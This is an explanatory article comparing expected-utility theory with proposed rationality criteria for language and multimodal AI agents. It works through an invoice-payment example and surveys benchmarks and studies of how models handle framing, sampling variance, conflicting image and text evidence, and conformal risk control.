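# Criteria of rationality for language and multimodal AI agents, compared with expected-utility rationality

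## Expected-utility rationality and the agents it is applied to

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of rational choice under uncertainty. Under it, an agent should weight the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known axioms in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to cases where the probabilities are not given. Philosophers mostly treat it as a normative theory of how people ought to decide, though classical economists often used it to describe how people do decide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out. Researchers now also apply it to software agents that run on language models, alongside several newer criteria of rationality, only some of which follow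 from expected utility.

### Language agents and multimodal agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A language agent is a system that uses such a model to choose actions, often with tools and over several steps. In a common design described in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the agent uses the model to summarise what it observes, stores the summary among its beliefs, and then uses the model to produce a plan that fits those beliefs and a stored set of desires. The characters in Smallville, a simulated town, work this way. The model receives a character's important memories from each day and generates a plan for the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) divides a language agent's actions into internal actions, which read or change its own memory, and external actions, which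 affect the world.

A multimodal agent is a language agent that also takes in images, sound or the contents of a screen. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, use "agent" more broadly, for anything from a single model to a group of models, tools and databases that work towards one goal.

Decision theorists usually have an individual person in mind. Language agents differ from people in a few ways that matter when applying decision theory to them.

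A language model can give different answers to the same question. The system draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the system always takes the most likely token, so the output should be fixed, but in practice it is not. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post, Horace He and colleagues sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because a server processes many users' requests together, the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums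 vary slightly with that order. When the team fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the system ran more slowly.

Repeated runs of an agent can differ in its actions as well as in harmless details of wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, five times per task, at temperature zero where the model supported it. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. All the models scored low, including recent ones.

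Answers also depend on the prompt, the text that the model receives. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 high-stakes scenarios, with a probability worded either as a gain ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") or as the matching loss (a 40% chance of not getting it). The advice changed category in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain"; flips between yes and no made up 0.6% of cases. In a follow-up with three models, answers to the two wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time, while repeats of the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, so sampling does not explain the effect.

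Models trained to write out reasoning before they answer choose differently from conversational models. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered 20 models choices between pairs of gambles and compared them with an ideal agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. Among the leading models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the ideal agent. The conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their choices shifted with the order of the options, with gain or loss wording, and with whether the prompt asked for an explanation. The test used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The benchmark is also narrower than expected utility, because an agent that dislikes risk can decline the higher expected payoff and still maximise expected utility, though risk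 aversion cannot justify choices that change with the order of the options.

### The formula and an invoice

Let L be a lottery, meaning an option that leads to outcome O₁ with probability p₁, outcome O₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Let u be a function that gives each outcome a number, its utility. The expected utility of L is then

EU(L) = u(O₁)·p₁ + u(O₂)·p₂ + … = Σₖ u(Oₖ)·pₖ

Suppose that a multimodal agent handles a company's bills and receives a blurred scan of an invoice. It can pay the invoice or query it with the supplier. Paying has utility 10 if the invoice is genuine and −50 if it is a forgery. Querying has utility 8 for certain, a little less than 10 because it takes time. Write c for the agent's credence that the invoice is genuine, that is, its degree of belief expressed as a probability. Then

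EU(pay) = 10c − 50(1 − c) = 60c − 50

EU(query) = 8

Paying is better only if 60c − 50 > 8, which means c > 58/60, or about 0.967. An agent that is 95% sure should still send the query, because paying would have an expected utility of 7, compared with 8 for the query. The threshold is high because a wrong payment yields 58 less utility than a query, while a right one yields only 2 more, so the agent needs odds of better than 29 to 1 that the payment is right.

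### The four axioms and the theorem

An obvious worry is where the 10, the −50 and the 8 come from, and why anyone should multiply them by probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by starting from preferences and deriving the numbers. Write A ≽ B for "the agent likes A at least as much as B" and A ∼ B for "the agent is indifferent between them". Write {pA, (1 − p)B} for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets them out, are these, with the direction of the symbol reversed:

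- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The comparisons line up in a single order.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1 − p)C} ∼ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the option in between.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then for any C and any p, {pA, (1 − p)C} ≽ {pB, (1 − p)C}. Mixing the same third possibility into both options, with the same probability, does not reverse the preference.

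In the invoice case, suppose there is a 30% chance that the payment system goes down before the agent can act. If the agent prefers paying to querying, independence requires it to prefer a 70% chance of paying to a 70% chance of querying, because the chance of a breakdown is the same either way. The usual defence of such axioms is that an agent that violates them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free, which is called a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives this argument for each axiom except continuity, where it does not quite succeed.

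The representation theorem applies to any set of lotteries that contains every mixture of any two of its members. An agent's preferences over such a set satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). Only the zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The functions that fit the preferences are therefore exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any real number.

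The 8 in the example places querying relative to the other two outcomes and is not an amount of satisfaction. On a scale where paying a forgery has utility 0 and paying a genuine invoice has utility 1, querying has utility 58/60, the same 0.967 as before. This utility is the probability of a genuine invoice at which the agent would be indifferent between querying and paying. Someone could measure it by offering the agent a choice between querying and lotteries with known odds, and adjusting the odds until it was indifferent. The theorem shows that if an agent satisfies the axioms, all such measurements are consistent with one another.

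### How Savage derives the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known, like the odds printed on a raffle ticket. A blurred scan comes with no odds. Savage therefore replaced lotteries with acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Paying the invoice is the act that yields 10 in the state "genuine" and −50 in the state "forged". Savage's version of the formula is

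U(f) = Σₛ u(f(s))·P(s)

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The probability function P now comes out of the theorem along with u.

The derivation starts from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose the agent can choose between two bets with the same prize. One wins if the invoice is genuine, and the other wins if a ball drawn at random from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100 has a number no higher than 90. If the agent prefers the bet on the invoice, it must think a genuine invoice is more likely than a ball in that range. When the cut-off is raised until the agent is indifferent between the bets, the cut-off gives its credence, as a percentage, that the invoice is genuine. Savage used comparisons of this kind to define "more probable than" and showed that, under six axioms, exactly one probability function matches all the agent's comparisons. The von Neumann–Morgenstern result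 then supplies the utilities.

Several of the axioms ensure that an agent's choices between bets reveal its beliefs. The size of the prize must not affect which event the agent stakes it on, and a prize must be worth the same whichever state obtains. The agent must also prefer some outcomes to others, because otherwise its choices reveal no beliefs. It is easy to assume that people meet this last condition, but since a hypothetical $100 in a prompt is only text, it is less clear what counts as a prize for a language agent.

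The uniqueness of Savage's probability function also depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent has preferences over every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states, even nonsensical ones. Richard Jeffrey's later version of the theory drops that assumption, but the probability function is then no longer unique. Two functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely can fit the same preferences. Inferring an agent's credences from its choices therefore requires strong assumptions about the agent.

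### Computing expected utility and behaving as if one did

Neither theorem concerns what happens inside the agent. An agent computes expected utilities if it represents credences and utilities and combines them using the formula. To behave as if it maximised expected utility, it only needs to make choices that fit the formula, which it could do by looking up the right action for each situation in a table.

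Ge and colleagues note that nobody explicitly designed language models to maximise expected payoff, yet the reasoning models came close to doing so on their gambles. An agent can also calculate expected utility correctly and fail to maximise it. For example, it can write out that 60 × 0.95 − 50 is 7, observe that 7 is less than 8, and pay the invoice anyway.

There is dispute about how much one can conclude from the as-if reading. On the standard interpretation, P represents the agent's beliefs and u its desires. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems can neither characterise credences and utilities nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility. Part of the difficulty is disagreement over what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take it to be a judgement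 that explains choices, while many economists identify it with the choices themselves. On the economists' reading, completeness holds automatically for any agent that has to choose. An agent's answer to a prompt that permits only "pay" or "query" therefore cannot show whether the agent had a preference to begin with.

Sampling makes it harder to tell what an agent prefers. An agent that pays in seven of ten identical runs might prefer paying and sometimes make mistakes, or it might be indifferent. The axioms concern a preference relation that either holds or doesn't, so a researcher must decide how to translate the 70% rate into a preference before applying them.

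### Coherence without correctness

An agent receives a blurred scan of an invoice that is plainly a forgery, since even in the scan the supplier's name is misspelt and the bank account belongs to somebody else. The agent misreads the scan and arrives at a credence of 0.99 that the invoice is genuine. Paying then has an expected utility of 9.4, against 8 for querying, so the agent maximises expected utility by paying, even though the company loses its money. A second agent, with the same utilities but a credence of 0.90, pays an invoice that turns out to be genuine. Its choice is irrational by the theory's standard despite the good outcome, because paying had an expected utility of only 4, against 8 for querying.

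The axioms require an agent's beliefs and preferences to be coherent with one another, but they do not require the beliefs to be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly calls decision theory a "minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside whether beliefs are reasonable and desires appropriate. Defenders can fairly reply that a theory of choice need not also be a theory of evidence. Still, for an agent whose most common failure may be misreading a document, the minimal account leaves out much of what a user would want to check.

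The experiments show the same gap between consistency and correctness. Zhang and colleagues treat the consistency and correctness of advice as separate properties, and most of their scenarios do not specify the utilities needed to determine which advice was right. On Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, an agent that fails a task in every run scores as well as one that succeeds in every run.

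### What the formula leaves open

The formula takes a credence as input, regardless of where it came from. Theorists usually add a rule for learning called conditionalisation, under which an agent that becomes certain of a proposition should adopt the credences it previously held conditional on that proposition. This rule does not set the agent's initial credences, and an agent that sees a blurred image rarely becomes certain of a proposition to which it could apply the rule.

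The axioms don't restrict an agent's goals either. An agent that assigns utility 10 to paying forgeries and −50 to paying honest suppliers could satisfy all of them. They also give no guidance on how long to think. A second look at the scan takes time and computation, but neither is included in the expected-utility sum unless someone adds "look again" as an option with its own utility.

It is also unclear whose preferences the axioms apply to. In a deployed invoice system, one model might read the scan, another decide, and ordinary code block payments above a limit. Each part could be coherent while the whole is not, or the reverse. In a small example from Zhang and colleagues, restating each problem so that both complementary probabilities appeared in the prompt reduced changes of advice between the gain and loss wordings from 34.2% to 6.7%. The models were the same, so if that system counts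 as more rational, the improvement is due to the model and the restating step together.

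## Four proposed axioms for language and multimodal agents

Expected utility theory assumes that an agent would make the same decision about an invoice whether it was scanned or typed, and it has no rule against misreading the scan. Language agents can decide differently depending on the format, and they can misread the scan. Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed four axioms aimed at the failures that researchers kept finding in these systems. Their survey appeared in its final form in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. It states the axioms as requirements in plain English, without an accompanying theorem.

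- Information grounding: an agent's decisions should rest on physical and factual reality. A flight-booking agent, for example, has to retrieve airports that exist. The target is hallucination, where a model produces fluent statements that nothing supports.
- Logical consistency: an agent should not contradict itself, and it should reach the same decision across equivalent versions of a problem, whatever the wording or medium. The target is framing effects, such as the shifts in advice between gain and loss wordings that Zhang and colleagues found.
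- Invariance from irrelevant context: information with no bearing on a decision should not change it. The target is models that lose the thread when someone adds a random or misleading sentence to a problem.
- Orderability of preference: an agent should be able to rank its options and choose the best one by its expected outcomes. The target is unstable rankings, especially from models that developers use to grade other models' answers.

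*Multi-Modal and Multi-Agent Systems Meet Rationality* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the survey's first version, explains that cognitive scientists rarely list grounding when they define rationality, because most humans, unlike text-only models, have senses that keep them in touch with the world.

The four axioms overlap. Some models change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the order of the options changes. Jiang and colleagues classify this as a violation of orderability, but it also violates logical consistency, since two orderings of the same options are equivalent versions of one problem. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) count the same behaviour as a failure of completeness. Because one fault can violate several axioms, the number of axioms an agent violates is a poor guide to how many faults it has.

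### Remedies for the first three axioms

Most of the methods that Jiang and colleagues match to their axioms come from researchers who did not describe their work as being about rationality.

The main way to improve grounding is retrieval, in which the system searches an outside collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. The case for retrieval comes from bounded rationality. A model's parameters can hold only so much information, and a model tends to make something up when it lacks the information it needs. An early example of retrieval is ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and looking things up. According to Jiang and colleagues, it reduced false positives from hallucination by 8.0% compared with reasoning alone.

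Debate and symbolic solvers are meant to improve logical consistency. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. This can catch mistakes, though the copies may all make the same mistake and agree on it. With a symbolic solver, the model translates the problem into a formal statement and an ordinary program works out the answer. The program always returns the same answer to the same statement, so any remaining inconsistency comes from the translation. If the model translates two wordings of a problem differently, the solver will give two answers, each correct for its formal statement.

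Consistency between text and images depends on shared representations. A multimodal model converts words and pieces of an image into lists of numbers in a common space, and training brings matching images and text close together in that space. The model should then process a scanned invoice and a typed copy similarly. Their representations still differ, so consistent decisions are more likely but not guaranteed.

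An agent can keep irrelevant context from affecting its decision by first reducing the problem to its essentials. For example, if a payment tool accepts only an amount, an account number and a supplier, the agent can't pass it a chatty remark from the covering email. However, this may also exclude a remark that is relevant to the payment.

### Utility functions and conformal risk control

Orderability is harder to train into a model. A common training method rewards answers that people rate highly, but Jiang and colleagues doubt it can produce an orderly ranking, because people's preferences are often inconsistent and differ from person to person. They describe ratings from other models as more stable across formats, but also cite evidence that models favour their own outputs when judging.

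Another remedy is to calculate expected utility explicitly. In a system called DeLLMa, a language model breaks a decision into parts and assigns utilities to the outcomes, and the system selects the action with the highest expected utility.

The survey also recommends conformal risk control, a statistical method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). A developer takes a model with an adjustable level of caution, measures its losses on past cases with known answers, and chooses the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss, plus a small safety margin, below a limit α. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, if that case is statistically interchangeable with the past ones and more caution never increases the loss.

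The margin comes from treating the unseen case as if it will go as badly as possible. If R(λ) is the average loss on n past cases at caution level λ, and B is the largest possible loss, the developer picks the smallest λ for which

(n·R(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies this rule to a reasoning model that can either submit an answer or withhold it. Submitting a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and any other outcome has a loss of 0. With 300 past problems and a limit of 6.5%, the setting may let through at most 18 wrong answers, because (18 + 1)/301 is about 6.31% and a nineteenth would raise the figure to 6.64%, which is over the limit. In a test where the guarantee's conditions held, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images of gut polyps to set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model missed. The average share missed over 1,000 random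 splits of the data was 9.87%.

To stay within the limit, the agent must sometimes decline to answer. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a minimum for how often. If a model's average loss is μ, its largest possible loss is M and the limit α is below μ, then any method that assumes nothing about the distribution of cases must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(M − α) of them. For a model that gets 20% of invoices wrong, with a limit of 5%, the minimum is about 15.8%. Even if all 158 abstentions in 1,000 cases were errors, 42 errors would remain among 842 answers, which is almost exactly 5%.

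Conformal risk control is an odd way to achieve orderability, because a cap on losses does not rank the options that fall under it. Jiang and colleagues want to combine it with utilities, so that a financial agent maximises utility while keeping its expected losses within a limit. But a cap can conflict with expected utility. Suppose the invoice agent from the earlier example is 97% sure that an invoice is genuine, so paying has an expected utility of 8.2, against 8 for querying. If the agent must also refuse any action with more than a 2.5% chance of paying a forgery, it will query, because paying carries a 3% chance. Now add a 30% chance that the system breaks down before the agent can do either. The chance of paying a forgery falls to 2.1%, so the agent pays. This reversal violates the independence axiom, because the breakdown would affect both options equally.

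The conformal guarantee holds on average over cases, and a company may have good legal reasons for a cap. But an agent that applies a cap to each decision is no longer an expected-utility maximiser.

### How the axioms relate to expected utility

| Axiom | Main remedies | Place in expected utility theory |
|---|---|---|
| Information grounding | Retrieval, tools, images | Absent |
| Logical consistency | Debate, symbolic solvers, shared representations | Presupposed |
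| Invariance from irrelevant context | Reducing the problem to its essentials | Presupposed |
| Orderability of preference | Utility functions, conformal risk control | Required |

Expected-utility theory presupposes logical consistency because it defines preferences over lotteries, regardless of their wording. "A 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of failure" describe the same lottery, so an agent cannot prefer one to the other within the theory. An agent whose advice changes with the wording therefore lacks the kind of preferences to which the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply, so it doesn't violate any of them.

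Someone could reconcile the agent's choices with the expected-utility axioms by treating "success, described as a gain" and "success, described as a loss avoided" as different outcomes. With enough distinctions of this kind, almost any pattern of choices would satisfy the axioms, so satisfying them would mean very little. Applying expected utility to a language agent therefore requires a rule about which descriptions count as equivalent, and this is probably the best argument for including logical consistency on the list.

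Jiang and colleagues do not define what makes context irrelevant, but expected utility offers a natural test. Information is irrelevant to a decision if learning it would leave the expected utility of every option unchanged. For example, the colour of a letterhead is irrelevant to whether the agent should pay, unless forgers tend to get the colour wrong. Without such a test, people who write distracting sentences for benchmarks have to use their own judgement about what an agent should ignore.

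### The missing independence axiom

Jiang and colleagues call their axioms necessary but not sufficient for rationality. They say a fuller account might include completeness, transitivity, monotonicity and decomposability, but they omit these axioms, which they consider more theoretical and not directly related to language and multimodal agents.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where orderability includes most of what the paper claims to set aside. It includes "comparability", which is the completeness axiom, as well as transitivity and "solvability", which is essentially continuity. It also includes a condition that lets an agent simplify a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries, which is roughly decomposability.

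Orderability does not include independence. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, whose textbook Jiang and colleagues cite for the omitted principles, include it under the name "substitutability". In section *9.1 Preferences and Utility*, they define a rational agent as one that obeys substitutability, completeness, transitivity, monotonicity, decomposability and continuity. They let readers decide whether this definition matches their intuitive idea of rationality.

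The gap matters because an agent can rank every lottery and still not maximise expected utility. For example, an agent might score each lottery by its average payoff minus a fifth of its standard deviation, a measure of spread. It prefers $8.50 for certain to a coin flip for $20 or nothing, because the scores are 8.5 and 8. But if it has a 50% chance of receiving $20 whatever it chooses, and otherwise gets the option it chose, the scores become about 13.1 for the $8.50 and 13.3 for the coin flip, so it prefers the flip. Its ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, but it violates independence, so the agent doesn't maximise the expected value of any utility function.

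The lack of a theorem also makes it unclear when to stop testing. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) argues that the classical axioms suit the evaluation of models because they are necessary and sufficient for a well-defined objective to fit the behaviour. If a model's answers pass all the checks, no further test of the same answers can show it to be irrational by that standard. The axioms proposed by Jiang and colleagues provide no such guarantee. But Andrews also points out that a model could pass with terrible beliefs and goals, and the grounding axiom is meant to address at least the beliefs.

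### Reality or evidence

Grounding as worded may not be necessary for rationality. Suppose a forger copies a supplier's letterhead and changes the account number on the supplier's website to match. The agent checks the invoice against the website, finds no discrepancy and pays. Its decision did not rest on factual reality, so by the axiom it was irrational. Most people would say the agent was deceived rather than irrational, and its choice is also rational under expected utility theory, which evaluates a choice by the agent's credences at the time. The axiom also wrongly counts an agent as grounded if it guesses an account number and happens to be right, even though it had no reason to believe the number was correct.

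In the abstract of the final version, Jiang and colleagues describe rational decisions as ones that align with evidence, a wording that handles both cases better. Their flight-booking example fits either reading, since an invented airport is neither real nor in the data, but the two readings differ when the data are wrong.

An evidence-based axiom would be harder to test. A benchmark can compare an answer with the facts, but judging an agent by its evidence requires a record of what it saw and a judgment about what that evidence supported. Users may also prefer the factual standard, since a company loses the same amount of money whether its agent was careless or deceived. That is a good reason to measure accuracy as well, but not every mistake is irrational.

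### Consistent outputs from an unchanged model

Jiang and colleagues concede that most of the methods they survey rely on external tools and so do not make the model itself more rational. Suppose a model supplies utilities and a program picks the action with the highest expected utility. If the model gives the same query a utility of 8 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, the program will choose correctly given the numbers each time, and each day's output will look rational. Whether the model's inconsistency matters depends partly on whether the agent is the model or the whole system.

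The paper proposing the axioms left open whether training could build these properties into a model. Tak and colleagues provide part of an answer. They found that, without an outside solver, models that write out their reasoning complied with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often than models that answer directly. Andrews suggests going further by penalising violations of the axioms during training.

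More reasoning is still not the same as more rationality. Jiang and colleagues call a lookup table inherently rational if it consistently matches each input to an output, even though it does no reasoning. By their own axioms this is too generous, because a table that matches every invoice to "pay" is consistent but ignores the evidence.

### STEER and other lists

Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) took the criteria in *STEER* from economics and listed 64 "elements of rationality". The elements cover arithmetic and probability, individual choices, games against other agents, and decisions on behalf of a group, such as votes and auctions. The team wrote templates for 49 of them, and GPT-4 Turbo used these to generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions. Two people checked a tenth of the questions and judged 98.54% of those valid.

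The elements form a graph in which harder ones depend on simpler ones, so a user can trace a model's failure back to a missing skill. Finding the best reply to an opponent, for example, depends on being able to maximise utility, which in turn depends on transitivity. The 2024 scores are now out of date (GPT-4 Turbo led the 14 models with 63.61% of answers correct), but they show that a finer list can reveal where a model improved, which a single score for orderability would hide. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to explain its reasoning, its score for avoiding the certainty effect, an inconsistent preference for sure gains, rose from 0.079 to 0.508, where 0 is the level of random guessing.

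Every STEER question needs one right answer, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms often permit several. Raman and colleagues settle such cases by assuming that utility is proportional to money. An agent that chooses a certain $45 over an even chance of $100 is therefore marked wrong, although both expected utility theory and Jiang and colleagues' axioms allow risk aversion. Raman and colleagues say they chose this standard as a simple reference point and do not think it is right for every circumstance.

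STEER would also fail an agent that cannot count votes under the Borda rule, which gives candidates points based on their place in each voter's ranking. Such an agent could satisfy all four of Jiang and colleagues' axioms, and it seems more natural to call it unskilled than irrational. But STEER supplies the facts of each problem in text, so an agent could get a perfect score even if it misreads scans, invents airports when it has to look them up, or pays a typed invoice but queries an identical scanned one. *STEER-ME* (2025), a successor, focuses on microeconomic reasoning.

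*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider range of tests, drawn from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and the study of groups. Some are questionnaires designed for people, in which a model gains points for reporting that it enjoys hard thinking or manages its emotions well. Neither trait is required by expected utility or by Jiang and colleagues. It is doubtful that a model's answers to such questions reveal how it behaves, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the questionnaires in training.

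In their game-theory tests, they count defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma as rational, since each player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other does. Most of the models they tested scored below humans on the games overall. But an agent that cares about the other player's payoff can cooperate and still maximise its own expected utility, and it would break none of Jiang and colleagues' axioms. A low score could therefore reflect either a failure to reason about the game or different goals.

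*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries to separate those two possibilities by replacing the list with a single quantity, the difference in utility between the reasoning strategy a model uses and its rational counterpart. An agent could be grounded, consistent and orderly and still do badly on this measure if a better strategy was available. But someone has to specify the utility function first, and an invented airport then counts as a failure only to the extent that it lowers utility.

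## Combining images with text and ignoring what is irrelevant

A grounded agent bases its decisions on evidence, but its sources can disagree. A scanned invoice might seem to show one amount and the covering email another. Jiang and colleagues' grounding axiom gives no rule for such cases, but statistics has one. Researchers have recently used it to test vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text.

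### How an ideal observer combines two sources

Suppose that a picture and a sentence each give the position of a marker on a line from 0 to 1. Both readings are right on average, but each has a random error, and the two errors are independent. Let a be the typical size of the image's error and b the typical size of the text's error (their standard deviations, whose squares are called variances). If the observer gives the image a weight of w and the text the remaining 1 − w, then

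answer = w × (image reading) + (1 − w) × (text reading)

The variance of the answer's error is w²a² + (1 − w)²b², which is smallest when

w = b² / (a² + b²)

The best weight on the image is therefore the text's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the image reading is 0.6 with a typical error of 0.05, and the text reading is 0.5 with a typical error of 0.10, then w = 0.0100/0.0125 = 0.8 and the answer is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. This answer has a typical error of about 0.045, slightly less than the image's 0.05. A plain average would have a typical error of 0.056, so the observer would do better to ignore the text than to give it equal weight.

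For a question with two possible answers, the observer multiplies odds. Suppose an agent initially thinks two invoice numbers are equally likely, then the scan favours the first by 10 to 1 and the email favours the second by 4 to 1. Together they favour the first number by 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. A blurrier scan would favour the first number by less, so the observer needs no separate weight for reliability.

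Expected utility theory does not require any of this, because it takes credences as given. The rule of multiplying the odds comes from conditionalisation and assumptions about how the sources go wrong, and it fails when those assumptions are false. If someone typed the email by copying the scan, the two share their errors, and multiplying the odds counts the same evidence twice. A very large disagreement is also a reason to doubt that both sources describe the same thing. An agent that has a scan for $100 and an email for $900 should find out which is wrong before it pays anything, and it certainly shouldn't pay the average of $500.

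### Blurred images and corrupted text

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether models follow the two-answer version of the rule. They assembled 2,765 questions, each with an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. For example, a scanned document shows the invoice number 100001, while the passage gives it as 52479. They made 36 versions of every question by combining six levels of image blur, from none to severe, with six levels of text corruption, from no words replaced with random ones to all of them. They treated neither answer as correct because they wanted to see which source a model followed.

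For each version, the researchers measured the odds that a model gave to the two answers when it had both sources, only the image, only the passage, or neither. If the model is an ideal observer, its odds with both sources follow from the other three measurements. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into a sum:

log-odds with both sources = prior log-odds + text evidence + image evidence

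Here the text evidence is how far the passage alone shifts the model's log-odds, and the image evidence is how far the image alone shifts them. To allow for bias, Barua and colleagues multiplied each kind of evidence by a weight, which would be 1 for an ideal observer. They estimated the weights from versions with at most one damaged source, then predicted the model's answers to new questions with both sources damaged. The table gives the share of variation in log-odds that the predictions accounted for (R²), averaged over three image sets.

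| Model | R² with both weights at 1 | R² with estimated weights | Text weight divided by image weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

The models seem to blend their sources. A rule in which the model follows only the source that is more decisive on its own fit worse, with an R² of 0.45 to 0.61. The weights also held up when the team damaged the sources in other ways, by blacking out pixels and making the passages vaguer.

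But the blending is biased. Qwen3.5 and GLM gave text evidence only about 56% to 68% of the weight they gave image evidence, while Qwen2.5 gave text more weight. When fitted to individual questions, every weight was below 1, so each source moved the models less when the other was present. Measurement noise may partly explain this, since weights fitted to averages over many questions were mostly higher. Even in those fits, the text weights for Qwen3.5 and GLM were only 0.55 to 0.74.

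Earlier researchers had reported that vision-language models have a "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the text evidence, which on undamaged inputs was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, because a passage states its answer outright while a picture has to be interpreted. A model can therefore underweight text and still follow it. For Qwen3.5 on photographs of real-world scenes, the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence and had 0.675 times the weight, so it contributed 1.94 times as much. On scanned documents the two contributions were about equal, and a slight blur made the model switch to the text.

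These are small models, though versions with up to 12 billion parameters gave similar fits. When the models reasoned before choosing, and their choice did not depend on how the options were labelled, it agreed with the measured odds 75% to 82% of the time. A bigger limitation for assessing rationality is that the test compares a model with its own readings of each source, so it can't detect a misread digit.

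### A marker on a ruler

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, asked six vision-language models to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob of varying width and noise, and a sentence gave its position as anything from an exact value to a range 0.5 wide. The correct positions were known, so the researchers could measure each model's error with the image alone and with the sentence alone. They calculated the ideal weights for the two sources from these errors, then made the sources disagree by 0.05 or 0.10.

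All six models relied more on the image when the ideal weight on it was higher, but they adjusted too little. If a model's weight on the image rose in step with the ideal weight, the slope between the two would be 1. The slopes were between 0.11 and 0.82. The average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across the models, where the ideal was 0.15 to 0.54. The slopes are closer to 1 when the ideal observer treats the middle of the stated range as the most likely position, and two models then reach 0.99. But a sentence that puts the marker "between 0.3 and 0.7" gives no reason to think 0.5 is more likely than 0.6, so the first comparison is fairer.

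Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. Models with an average image weight of 0.3 were therefore often copying the text on most trials and reading the image on the rest. Switching like this can produce the right average answer but a larger error. In the earlier example, an agent that reported the image reading 80% of the time and the text reading otherwise would have the right average answer, 0.58, but its mean squared error would be 0.004, twice that of an agent that blended the readings every time.

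Some models also relied too much on images. Given a clean image and a sentence with an exact position, Qwen3-VL-32B put 0.70 of its weight on the image.

Prior beliefs are another source of evidence. Xie and Alanwar recoloured familiar objects in photographs, producing purple bananas and green stop signs, and asked models for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object". Using the name lowered the probability that a model reported the colour in the image by 0.04 to 0.09. Some influence is reasonable because bananas are usually yellow, but it should be close to zero in a clear photograph and grow as the colour fades. In five of the six models, it did grow in relative terms.

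The same researchers tested robot-control models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. They replaced the instruction with one for a different task that was possible in the same scene. When ten training tasks had shared a single scene, a model called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. When each training task had its own arrangement of objects, it did so at most 1% of the time and instead did the task that went with the arrangement. Another model, π0.5, did the instructed task in 28% of such cases and completed neither task in 42%. In training, the arrangement alone had been enough to identify the task, so ignoring the words caused errors only when the instruction and the arrangement disagreed.

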